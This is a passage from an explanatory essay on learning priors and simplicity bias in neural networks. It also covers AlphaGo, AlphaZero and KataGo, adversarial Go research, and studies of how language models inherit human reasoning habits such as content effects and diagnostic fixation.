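The left side is the probability that algorithm *A* reaches performance *φ*. P(*f*) is the probability that the world presents problem *f*, and the last term is the probability that the algorithm reaches *φ* on that problem. Since P(*f*) contains everything about the world and the last term contains everything about the algorithm, an algorithm does well only if its strengths match the problems that come up. Wolpert gives the same answer to people who say that a preference for short programs refutes the theorem. He thinks they have assumed a prior, which is consistent with the theorem.

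The theorem has limits that matter for comparing machines with people. It compares algorithms after the same number of distinct attempts, regardless of how long they take, so it doesn't account for the advantage of a machine that makes a million attempts while a person makes ten. It also allows one algorithm to beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and lose only slightly on many. Wolpert mentions exceptions as well, such as co-evolution, where candidates compete against each other.

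### Neural networks favour simple rules

If every successful learner needs a prior, a neural network must have one even when nobody has deliberately written it in. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) looked for this prior in a problem small enough to study in detail. Seven yes-or-no inputs give 128 cases, and a rule assigns each case a yes or a no. The researchers trained networks on 64 cases and tested them on the other 64.

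About 2 × 10^19 rules agree with all 64 training cases and differ only on the rest. A learner that picks one of these rules at random, with no preference among them, fits the training cases perfectly but does no better than a coin toss on the test.

To find out what networks prefer before training, Mingard and colleagues set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. There are about 3 × 10^38 possible rules, so if all were equally likely, the same one would almost never turn up twice. In fact simple rules came up far more often than complex ones, and the probability of a rule fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. (The true Kolmogorov complexity is impossible to compute, so the researchers estimated it by how well a standard method compressed the rule's list of answers.)

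The researchers then weakened the preference by drawing the random weights from a wider range. After training, these networks did significantly worse than the original ones on simple rules, and both kinds did badly on very complex rules. This is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success, because the researchers changed the preference themselves and saw performance change with it.

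Even the altered networks gave the simplest rules about 10^25 times the average probability, but this bias was too weak. The number of possible rules roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the complex rules that happen to fit the training cases together outweigh the simple ones unless the bias toward simplicity is strong enough to offset their greater number.

These were small networks on an artificial task, but Goldblum and colleagues found a similar preference in language models. GPT-3, an early large language model, was much more likely to generate number sequences with short descriptions than ones with long descriptions, and this preference was stronger in its larger versions. Language models with random weights, not yet trained on any text, also favoured simple sequences.

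### Where the priors come from

Some of a machine's prior comes from the representation its designers choose. A chess program that receives the board as a grid starts with information about which squares are neighbours, which it would have to discover if it received the same squares in a scrambled list.

The architecture, or the way a network's parts connect, contributes more. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) study what they call the "dumbest possible" way to learn, which is to choose a network's weights at random from all the settings that fit the training data. They prove that this works if a much smaller network could also explain the data. If the small network has width *w* and depth *d*, the large one has width *W* and depth *D*, and there are *n* training examples, then with high probability the chance of a wrong prediction on a new case is at most *wdWD*/*n*, ignoring some smaller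 factors. The large network can reproduce the small one in an enormous number of ways, and with enough data these outweigh the settings that fit the training examples but fail elsewhere.

Both this learner and the coin-tossing one choose at random among everything that fits, but Mingard and colleagues' coin-tossing learner gave every *rule* the same chance, while Madhow and Wang's gives every *setting of the weights* the same chance. Many more settings produce simple rules than complex ones, so choosing evenly among settings strongly favours simple rules. A designer who tries to be neutral therefore still has to decide what to be neutral about.

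Training data then determine which patterns a particular network comes to expect. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the data, which includes both a rule and corrections for the cases the rule gets wrong. Suppose a network has to recognise cows, and nearly all its photographs of cows show them on grass. "Green background" is a short rule with few exceptions. With many more photographs, including enough of cows on beaches, the corrections add up until a longer rule about the shape of a cow makes the total description shorter. In the paper's experiments on partly artificial data, networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features much as the theory predicts.

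The objective, the quantity that training optimises, can also introduce a prior. Designers often add a penalty for large weights, and *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) describes this as equivalent to a prior under which small weights are more likely. Madhow and Wang cite earlier findings that common optimisers, the procedures that adjust the weights, also tend to reach particular kinds of solution, such as those with small weights, even when many others fit the data equally well.

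*Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* also distinguishes hard biases, which make some solutions impossible, from soft ones, which only make them less likely. Keeping the paper flat in the nine dots puzzle is a hard bias because it rules out the one-line solution. Under a soft bias, a search may still find the solution given enough data or attempts.

A preference for simple rules can also be a handicap. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, prefer simplicity so strongly that they fail to learn from some data sets researchers have constructed when the data contain errors. According to *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026), engineers can adjust this preference by changing the activation function, a formula that each unit of the network applies to its input. The choice of function affects which answers the system is likely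 to find.

### Learned guidance in chess

In 2018, a chess program with a learned prior beat another that searched far more positions. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, described AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned by playing against copies of itself. Its opponent was Stockfish, the winner of a 2016 computer chess championship. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, but AlphaZero won 155 of their 1,000 games and lost six.

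For each position, AlphaZero's network assigned a probability to every possible move and estimated how the game would end. The search favoured moves that had high probabilities, had led to promising positions, and had not yet been explored much. The network's probabilities served as a proposal distribution, and the preference for less explored moves kept the search from spending all its time on the moves with the highest probabilities.

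AlphaZero beat Stockfish even with a tenth of the thinking time, when it examined only about one ten-thousandth as many positions. According to Chess.com's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, Stockfish began to come out ahead only when it had thirty times as much time as AlphaZero. DeepMind's summary for general readers, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), says that a human grandmaster considers hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and conventional chess programs tens of millions. Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's selective search "arguably a more humanlike approach".

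Stockfish also had guidance, because strong players and programmers had given it detailed rules for judging positions and many tricks for deciding which moves to examine. The match therefore compared learned guidance with handmade guidance. AlphaZero also did far more work on each position and ran on specialised chips, so the figures don't mean that it used a thousandth of the computation. Before the match, it had trained for nine hours while 5,000 such chips generated practice games. It needed less search during a game partly because it had already done so much search in training.

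### The bitter lesson

AlphaZero's win fits the argument of *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make good use of computation have proved the most effective by a large margin. Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, which would make human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But over slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing power becomes available. In Michael Nielsen's summary of the essay, the methods that can use it, notably search and learning, then overtake those that depend on expert knowledge. Sutton concludes that building in "how we think we think" does not work in the long run.

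The no free lunch theorem would refute the claim that human intuition limits machines if the claim meant that the best machine has no assumptions. The claim is easier to defend if it means that machines should learn their priors instead of receiving them from people. Unlike a fixed rule that an expert writes into a program, a learned prior can improve with more data and computation.

The earlier solver with ten favourites supports this reading, because its favourites had to be far more reliable to help when it had unlimited attempts than when it had only a few. Cheaper computation allows more attempts, so a human hint has to be more reliable to be useful. If the hint is a hard bias that rules out the answer, the solver won't find it however much computation it has.

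The history of the field also supports Sutton. Goldblum and colleagues describe how engineers once designed separate features by hand for tasks such as image recognition, then switched to neural networks, and now use transformers for many kinds of data.

But general methods also have built-in structure. In *A Better Lesson*, a reply to Sutton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks linked Sutton's essay to a belief among many newcomers to AI that massive computing power is better than designing any specialised structure. People also designed the structure of the networks that benefit from this computing power. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), which examines a theory of universal learning, argues that every learning method, including deep neural networks, must make restrictive assumptions.

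AlphaZero had no human games to learn from, but its designers gave it the rules, a board laid out as a grid, and a convolutional network. Silver and colleagues explain that this kind of network suits Go, because the rules are the same across the board and depend on neighbouring points. It suits chess less well, because a pawn can move two squares only from its starting row and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. The same design succeeded at both games, so its assumptions were useful in Go and loose enough not to prevent success in chess. Sutton can fairly point out that none of these assumptions concerned chess strategy.

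Goldblum and colleagues' findings suggest that such general methods do well on so many problems because real data tend to have simple structure and neural networks tend to favor it. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks where the range of problems suited to these methods ends. One likely limit is how many attempts are practical. A chess program can play millions of practice games, but a company cannot run millions of clinical trials to find one good drug, so it still has reason to start with what its chemists already believe.

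## What happens when machines learn without human examples?

AlphaZero, the chess program described above, grew out of a series of Go programs that relied less and less on human games. Board games are a good test of whether human examples hold a machine back, because the rules determine who wins, so a program can learn which moves work without anyone telling it.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. Players have about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and a game lasts around 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation.

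### How AlphaGo worked

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used two kinds of neural network to reduce the search to a manageable size.

The *policy network* gave each legal move a probability. The researchers trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict which move the human player had made, and it was right 57% of the time on positions outside its training data. The search tried moves with higher probabilities first.

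The *value network* estimated who would win from a given position, so the search did not have to play every line out to the end. To train it, the researchers copied the first policy network and improved the copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. They then had it play itself millions of times and trained the value network to predict the winners.

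AlphaGo's search chose among moves in much the same way as AlphaZero's. At each position in its tree of possible continuations, it followed the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *u*, where *u* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*)

*Q* is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to so far, *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game from there. After the search, it played the move it had tried most often.

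### Move 37

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1. Its 37th move in the second game became famous because it looked unlike anything a person would play. Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui as saying that no experienced player would have chosen the move, and that AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a person would. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but that when he saw the move he decided that "surely, AlphaGo is creative."

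The version of AlphaGo that played move 37 had learned from human games before it played itself, although Fan Hui explained the move by saying that human tradition and teaching did not influence AlphaGo's decisions. The one-in-ten-thousand figure presumably came from a network trained to predict human moves. If so, AlphaGo had something like a human player's intuition about move 37, and that intuition was strongly against the move.

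With this formula, the search could still choose a move that the policy network rated as unlikely. Suppose the network gives the most natural move a probability of 0.3 and a strange one 0.0001. If the two otherwise look equally good, the search will try the natural move about 3,000 times before the strange one has the larger bonus. Once the search tries the strange move, a good evaluation raises its *Q* and brings the search back to it. Move 37 was very unlikely under AlphaGo's prior but still inside its box, because the program could make many attempts and evaluate the results with a value network trained on wins and losses.

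The human games may even have made the search broader. Silver and Huang's team found that AlphaGo played better when the original policy network, trained on human games, guided its search than when the self-trained one did, even though the self-trained network was stronger by itself. They suggest that people choose "a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best move.

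### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind removed the human games altogether. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned entirely by self-play. It used a single network in place of separate policy and value networks, as AlphaZero later did. For every move in a practice game, the program ran 1,600 simulations, which usually led to a much better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates of the outcome closer to the actual results. The improved network guided the next round of games.

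A learner of this kind could easily stop trying moves that looked bad early in training. To prevent this, the researchers mixed random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter, so that any legal move might be tried. They also let the program fill in its own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones safe. This is usually a terrible idea, and all previous programs had a fixed rule against it, but AlphaGo Zero had to learn a tendency to avoid it.

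After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million practice games, it beat that version 100–0.

Silver and Schrittwieser's team also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. This network predicted professional moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's did, but the self-taught program was beating it within its first 24 hours of training. The team took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero might play in a qualitatively different way from people.

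This comparison alone doesn't show that human examples hold a program back. The human-trained network had learned only to imitate, while AlphaGo Zero had learned to win. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison, because it learned from human games first and then improved by almost the same self-play method as AlphaGo Zero. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. Starting from human games therefore gave Master no lasting advantage, and may have held it back. (Master also kept some hand-made features and simulated playouts, so the human games may not account for the whole difference.)

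AlphaGo Zero's game still had much in common with human play. After three hours of training it played greedily for captures, as human beginners do, and after 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive. It also rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use. At 47 hours, the sequence it played most often was one common among professionals, but it later switched to a variation that nobody had known. Human players had evidently found much of what works in Go over the centuries, but not all of it.

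AlphaGo Zero sometimes learned things in a different order than people do. Ladders, which are capturing sequences that can zigzag across the whole board, are one of the first things people learn about Go, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later in its training.

### Why StarCraft agents started with human games

A self-taught program can learn only from what it tries, and in some games it will probably never try a good strategy. In StarCraft II, players must build an economy and control an army at the same time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players.

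AlphaStar first learned basic strategies by imitating human games. According to Google DeepMind (2019), this let it beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games. DeepMind then had many versions of the program compete in a league, which kept producing new strategies and ways to counter them. The league's first agents had all learned from human games (Google DeepMind, 2019).

An invented example shows how much starting from imitation can matter. Suppose a plan works only if the player gets 20 choices in a row right. A player with a one in ten chance of getting each choice right will carry out the plan about once in 10^20 games. If imitation raises that chance to one in two for each choice, the plan succeeds about once in a million games, which is often enough for a program to learn from it.

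A program can get around this problem if each correct choice improves its results a little, since it can then learn the choices one at a time. But a half-finished plan is often worse than no plan. A StarCraft player who saves up for advanced units is weaker until they arrive, so a program that never gets that far will learn not to save. Human examples get the program to the point where saving improves its results.

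### When a good move depends on other people

With enough practice, StarCraft programs could in principle do without human examples. In games that involve cooperation, even unlimited practice may not be enough. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains the difference. Given enough computing power and memory, self-play can solve any finite game between two players in which one's gain is the other's loss. A perfect strategy for such a game is safe against every opponent, so the program doesn't need to know how people usually play. But when players have to cooperate, a strategy that works perfectly among copies of the program may fail with people.

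If a program learns to drive in a city where all the other drivers are copies of itself, they might settle on the left or the right side of the road, and either works well. If the program then has to drive in a country where people keep to the other side, it will cause accidents, and more practice with its copies won't help. Similarly, a program that developed its own way of communicating through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

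Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory but need one another's support to make progress. In the "no-press" version, they can't exchange messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. Earlier programs that learned this game purely by self-play did badly with humans or human-like agents, as did programs for the cooperative card game Hanabi. Self-play has succeeded in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate, so having more than two players is not in itself the obstacle.

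An experiment in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) shows programs moving away from human conventions as they train. Some agents used a fixed network, trained on human games, to suggest the moves they considered during training. Others kept updating that network as they learned. Fixing the network generally made agents more effective against human-like opponents, and so did stopping training early. When the network changed along with the rest of the agent, training drifted too easily from strategies that people would fit in with. (The opponents in these tests were programs that imitated people.)

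A later method, called piKL, lets an agent plan ahead but penalises plans that differ too much from what a model of human play would do. In many games, it predicts people's moves more accurately than simple imitation does. When a program has human partners, which moves are good depends partly on human habits. A program that ignored those habits would have more moves to choose from, but the extra moves would conflict with what its partners expect.

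### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go players have no partners to misunderstand, and self-taught programs play far better than people. Yet these programs still have weaknesses that an amateur would not. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found some by training a program to play against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero.

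The researchers trained their attacking program only to beat KataGo, not to play Go well. It played game after game against a fixed copy of KataGo, and during its search it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's next move. It had to obey the ordinary rules of Go.

The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers blocked this attack with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and trained a new attacker. The new attacker learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, and then captured the entire ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often didn't fall until one move before the capture.

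More search didn't solve the problem. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move even on expensive home computers, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

The attacker was otherwise a bad player, and human amateurs could beat it. Yet it beat KataGo, which could beat professionals. Rankings of strength usually assume this doesn't happen.

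People could also use the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other leading Go programs.

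KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals practised with it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. People also seem not to have thought of the ring attack until a machine found it. Once they had seen it, they could learn to use it and to defend against it.

### Attempts to close the gap

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its practice games from positions with these rings. The original attack soon stopped working, but when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

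Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had been trained on more of the ring positions. They put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds of training in which an attacker learned to beat it and it learned to defend itself. Finally, they trained a new Go program that used a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. New attackers beat all three programs.

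| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (May 2023) | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| More practice on ring positions (December 2023) | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version of KataGo | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Further practice, with the newest attacks added (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
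| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. Its network received information about that rule throughout training.

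The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 65% of games at 4,096 positions per move won only 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. The separately trained attacker that won 81% in the table won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions. KataGo could also learn to stop any particular attack with little computation, but it didn't learn the general idea, which people pick up quickly. To a person, the various rings look much alike and are about equally easy to deal with, but a program that had learned to handle one kind often failed on the next.

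KataGo's developer suspected that its convolutional network, which is biased towards local patterns, had learned a way of judging whether a group is safe that fails for very large groups. The transformer experiment is evidence against this explanation, because ring attacks also beat the new program, which had a different architecture and learned only from its own games. However, the new program was somewhat weaker than KataGo, and *Adversarial policies in Go* rates it "just shy of superhuman" when it examines 32,768 positions per move.

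Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, although they have not ruled out a more general problem with neural networks. A program like KataGo that trains only against copies of itself rarely meets an opponent that tries to build these strange rings. If it misjudges them, its copies do too, so neither side has a reason to build them and training never corrects the mistake. Human players, who face many kinds of opponents, had at least learned to count the empty points next to a large group.

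### Can people learn what the machines found?

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn chess concepts from a machine. They developed a way to extract concepts from AlphaZero that appeared to go beyond existing human knowledge, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters got better at solving positions of this kind after studying the examples, which suggests that the concepts don't depend on abilities people lack.

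This suggests that people could understand some of AlphaZero's ideas but had not thought of them. But the study included only four players, and solving selected positions is easier than recognising during a game that an unfamiliar idea applies. We also can't tell from the study what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to analyze more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, they report that players made better decisions after programs such as AlphaGo appeared, and that this improvement was associated with more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation. They say only that AI "may have" caused the improvement. A separate study of nearly 750,000 moves, described in the University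 at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, found that players made better decisions when they used strategies the AI suggested.

But Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* that other researchers have found professionals converging on fewer patterns. Both findings can be true. If every professional copies the same new opening from the same program, their moves are historically new but more alike than before, so the range of moves people consider may have shifted without widening.

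Cerioli and colleagues studied another kind of change, in how much the fights on different parts of the board depend on one another. They used KataGo to predict who would control each point at the end of the game, then added a stone at random and recorded which groups and contested areas shifted together. From many such trials they calculated a number they call the position's tension. High tension means that a move in one corner can affect the outcome in several other places.

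In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension began rising after 2008, well before AlphaGo and around the time weaker Go programs based on tree search were appearing. It increased sharply to a peak in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. AlphaGo may have sped up the rise, but it can't have started it. Professionals also now play slightly closer to the previous move than they used to, so the rise probably doesn't come from a simple habit such as spreading stones more widely. The researchers think players have learned to leave more situations unresolved at once, although people still make more mistakes as the fights accumulate.

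In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's number one Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that the program's second move in the first game upset Shin's plans. It placed a stone at an unusual distance from one of his, where people would normally play closer or extend along the side. Shin estimated that the move set KataGo back about a point, but it made his month of preparation useless and he lost. A surprising move can evidently work against a person even if it is not particularly good.

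In the second game, KataGo played one of the long corner sequences that AI had introduced to Go. Shin Jin-seo followed it for more than 50 moves without a mistake, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, and won both that game and the third. In The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the professional Park Jung-sang says that without ten years of learning from AI, people would have struggled even with a three-stone handicap. But Shin said he still couldn't be sure of beating KataGo regularly with two stones, and before the match he had said that people cannot beat AI in an even game.

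### A circuit that nobody would have designed

Machines can also search without human examples by artificial evolution, which makes random changes to candidate designs and keeps those that perform best. In 1996 the British researcher Adrian Thompson used this method to configure a reprogrammable chip to tell two tones apart. The evolved circuit relied on physical effects in the chip that an engineer would normally exclude, and it worked poorly outside the conditions in which it had evolved.

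Engineers avoid such effects because they want a circuit to work on every chip of the same type and at different temperatures. Thompson's procedure tested candidates under much narrower conditions, so it did not select for circuits that would work elsewhere. Engineers following their usual rule would not have found this solution, but they would also have avoided its main defect, which was its dependence on the test conditions.

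## Do models trained on human writing inherit human habits of thought?

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but language models learn mostly from what people have written. A base model is trained only to predict text, and it improves by giving a higher probability to what people wrote next. If writers tend to give the familiar answer, a model will predict their text better by expecting that answer.

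*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways a model could acquire human habits. It might copy people's mistakes, or it might develop the same shortcuts as people because those shortcuts work. Most of what people write is believable, so a model that leans towards believable conclusions predicts text more accurately. Removing every bad argument from the training text would stop the copying but leave the shortcut just as useful.

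A model may also not inherit everything from the people whose writing it learns from. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives the example of asking people for new fitness products. A birdwatcher might suggest a hiking app that follows seasonal migration, while a sedentary software engineer might suggest turning exercise into a game. A single model has learned from the writing of both. But it has never lifted anything or lost its balance, and people seldom write down what everyone with a body already knows. A model could therefore have a wider range of ideas than any one person and still lack some knowledge that a child has.

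### Judging an argument by its conclusion

When people judge whether an argument is valid, its subject matter influences them, even though validity depends only on logic. Psychologists call this a content effect. For example, many people accept that if all students read, and some people who read also write essays, then some students write essays. Far fewer accept an argument of the same form which concludes that some students are professors, although neither argument is valid. In a classic experiment from 1983, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

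Lampinen and colleagues gave new problems of this kind to people and to five language models that are now several generations old (Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5). Both people and models were more accurate when the logically correct answer was also the more believable one. The main error in both groups was accepting an argument because its conclusion sounded true.

Another task used a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Checking the rule requires turning over D and 7, since only a D paired with something other than 3 breaks it, but most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The five models also did better with realistic rules, although the advantage was only marginally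 significant for two of them.

However, the models solved the card puzzle more often than the people did, and they made different mistakes. People tended to pick the two cards the rule mentions, while the models were more likely than people to pick a card the rule didn't apply to. On a very easy task, such as completing "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", content didn't significantly affect the accuracy of either people or models.

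### Do newer models still do this?

The best models have largely stopped making this mistake on simple arguments. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 arguments, using four styles of prompt. They compared each model's accuracy when logic and plausibility agreed with its accuracy when they conflicted. Some of their results were:

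| Model | Correct when logic and plausibility agree | Correct when they conflict | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | +7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | +31.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | +46.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 |

The large differences are less informative than they look. Half the arguments contained made-up words such as "blargs", and the researchers counted nonsense conclusions as not believable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the first group were invalid, but only 20 of the 78 in the second. A model that called every argument invalid, regardless of believability, would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, recognising only 16% of the valid arguments, and that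 tendency alone would produce a difference of about 43 points. Gemma tended to accept too many arguments, which helps explain its negative result.

The scores at the top of the table don't have this problem, because a model that is right 98% of the time in both groups can't be relying much on plausibility. But short arguments of this kind come in a limited number of forms, and a model may learn to handle them without losing the habit of relying on plausibility.

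Harder tasks suggest that some of the habit remains. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models give up a belief when new evidence goes against it. Some of its problems involve default reasoning, or drawing conclusions that hold unless there is an exception, such as assuming that a bird can fly until you learn it's a penguin. The researchers found a significant bias towards the earlier belief in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. GPT-5.1 scored 0.94 on their measure of this bias for default reasoning but 0.25 for simpler problems about what members of a category have in common. Extended thinking, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, suppressed the bias in one version of Qwen3.

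A 2026 competition for researchers treated content effects as a problem still to be solved. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), it scored each system by

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + *CE*))

where *CE* is the size of the content effect, so only a system with no content effect kept its full accuracy as its score. One entry, described in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), used a language model only to translate each argument into logical formulas. A theorem prover, a program that works by formal rules, then decided whether the argument was valid. The same paper cites evidence that language models do learn ways of reasoning that don't depend on content, but that these are entangled with their knowledge of the world. If so, the model has learned the logic and the habit together, and which of them decides the answer depends on the problem.

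### Red herrings and stereotyped patients

Researchers have also tested language models for the fixation that people showed in the water-jar and chess experiments. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) used 618 puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort 16 clues into four groups, each with its own connection. The setters include clues that seem to fit more than one group, so the first connection a player notices is often wrong.

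We can't learn much about current models from those of 2023, but a newer test also depends on connections that don't come to mind easily. *CRESOWLVE* (Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,061 questions from a Russian television quiz in which teams of six have a minute to work out an answer. In English, GPT-5.4 got 21% right without extended thinking and 53% with a medium amount. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 76% at its highest setting. Models still did up to 17 points worse on questions that needed a creative connection than on factual ones, often because they had the relevant facts but failed to connect them.

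These scores may be somewhat too high, because the questions and answers have been public for years and the researchers found some evidence that models had seen them in training. But that exposure wouldn't easily explain why the same model improves so much when it thinks for longer. Extra computation seems to help a model get past its first idea, whereas offering people money to solve the candle problem quickly didn't help them.

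*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) provides a more practical test, with 100 multiple-choice medical questions in which a familiar pattern points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes blood thinners, which commonly raises the question of bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain, so this is impossible. About half the questions also let the test-taker ask for more information, which was sometimes the right choice.

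Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. These models were also overconfident, often giving the same wrong answer when researchers repeated a question with a trivial change to the patient's age. When asked about taking blood pressure from an amputated limb, o1 proposed using a special forehead cuff, which does not exist.

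The models and the physicians did not always fail on the same questions, and the physicians did not share all of DeepSeek-R1's blind spots. There were 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 reliably answered nine of these correctly and eight incorrectly. It's hard to tell from these results how much fixation the models had inherited, because the questions were written to exploit the way models complete familiar text. Questions written to exploit the habits of physicians might have reversed the result.

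These models date from early 2025 or before, and a higher score on the same questions would not by itself show that newer ones fixate less. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, measured fixation more directly. They made 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The first case in each pair describes a typical patient. The second keeps most of the description but changes the few details that distinguish the disease from a similar one, so the correct diagnosis changes too. Their main measure is

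trap rate = pairs where the model repeats the first diagnosis / pairs where it got the first case right

The denominator leaves out cases where the model didn't know the disease. The researchers tested 17 systems, including GPT-5, and report that leading models diagnosed the typical cases well but had "severe" trap rates. GPT-5 completely ignored the decisive symptoms in more than 35% of its errors, and in others it mentioned them but explained them away. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and found 96% sound, so faulty cases probably account for few of the errors.

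Fixation of this kind might come more from the form of medical writing than from the way doctors think. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports that models fail to gather the information they need in much the same way as inexperienced humans. The paper suggests that both have learned mainly from cases written up after the facts were known. A textbook case states that the patient had a stiff neck, but seldom shows the doctor deciding to check for it. Newer models tended to do better, although none exceeded 68%.

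### Why do different models have the same ideas?

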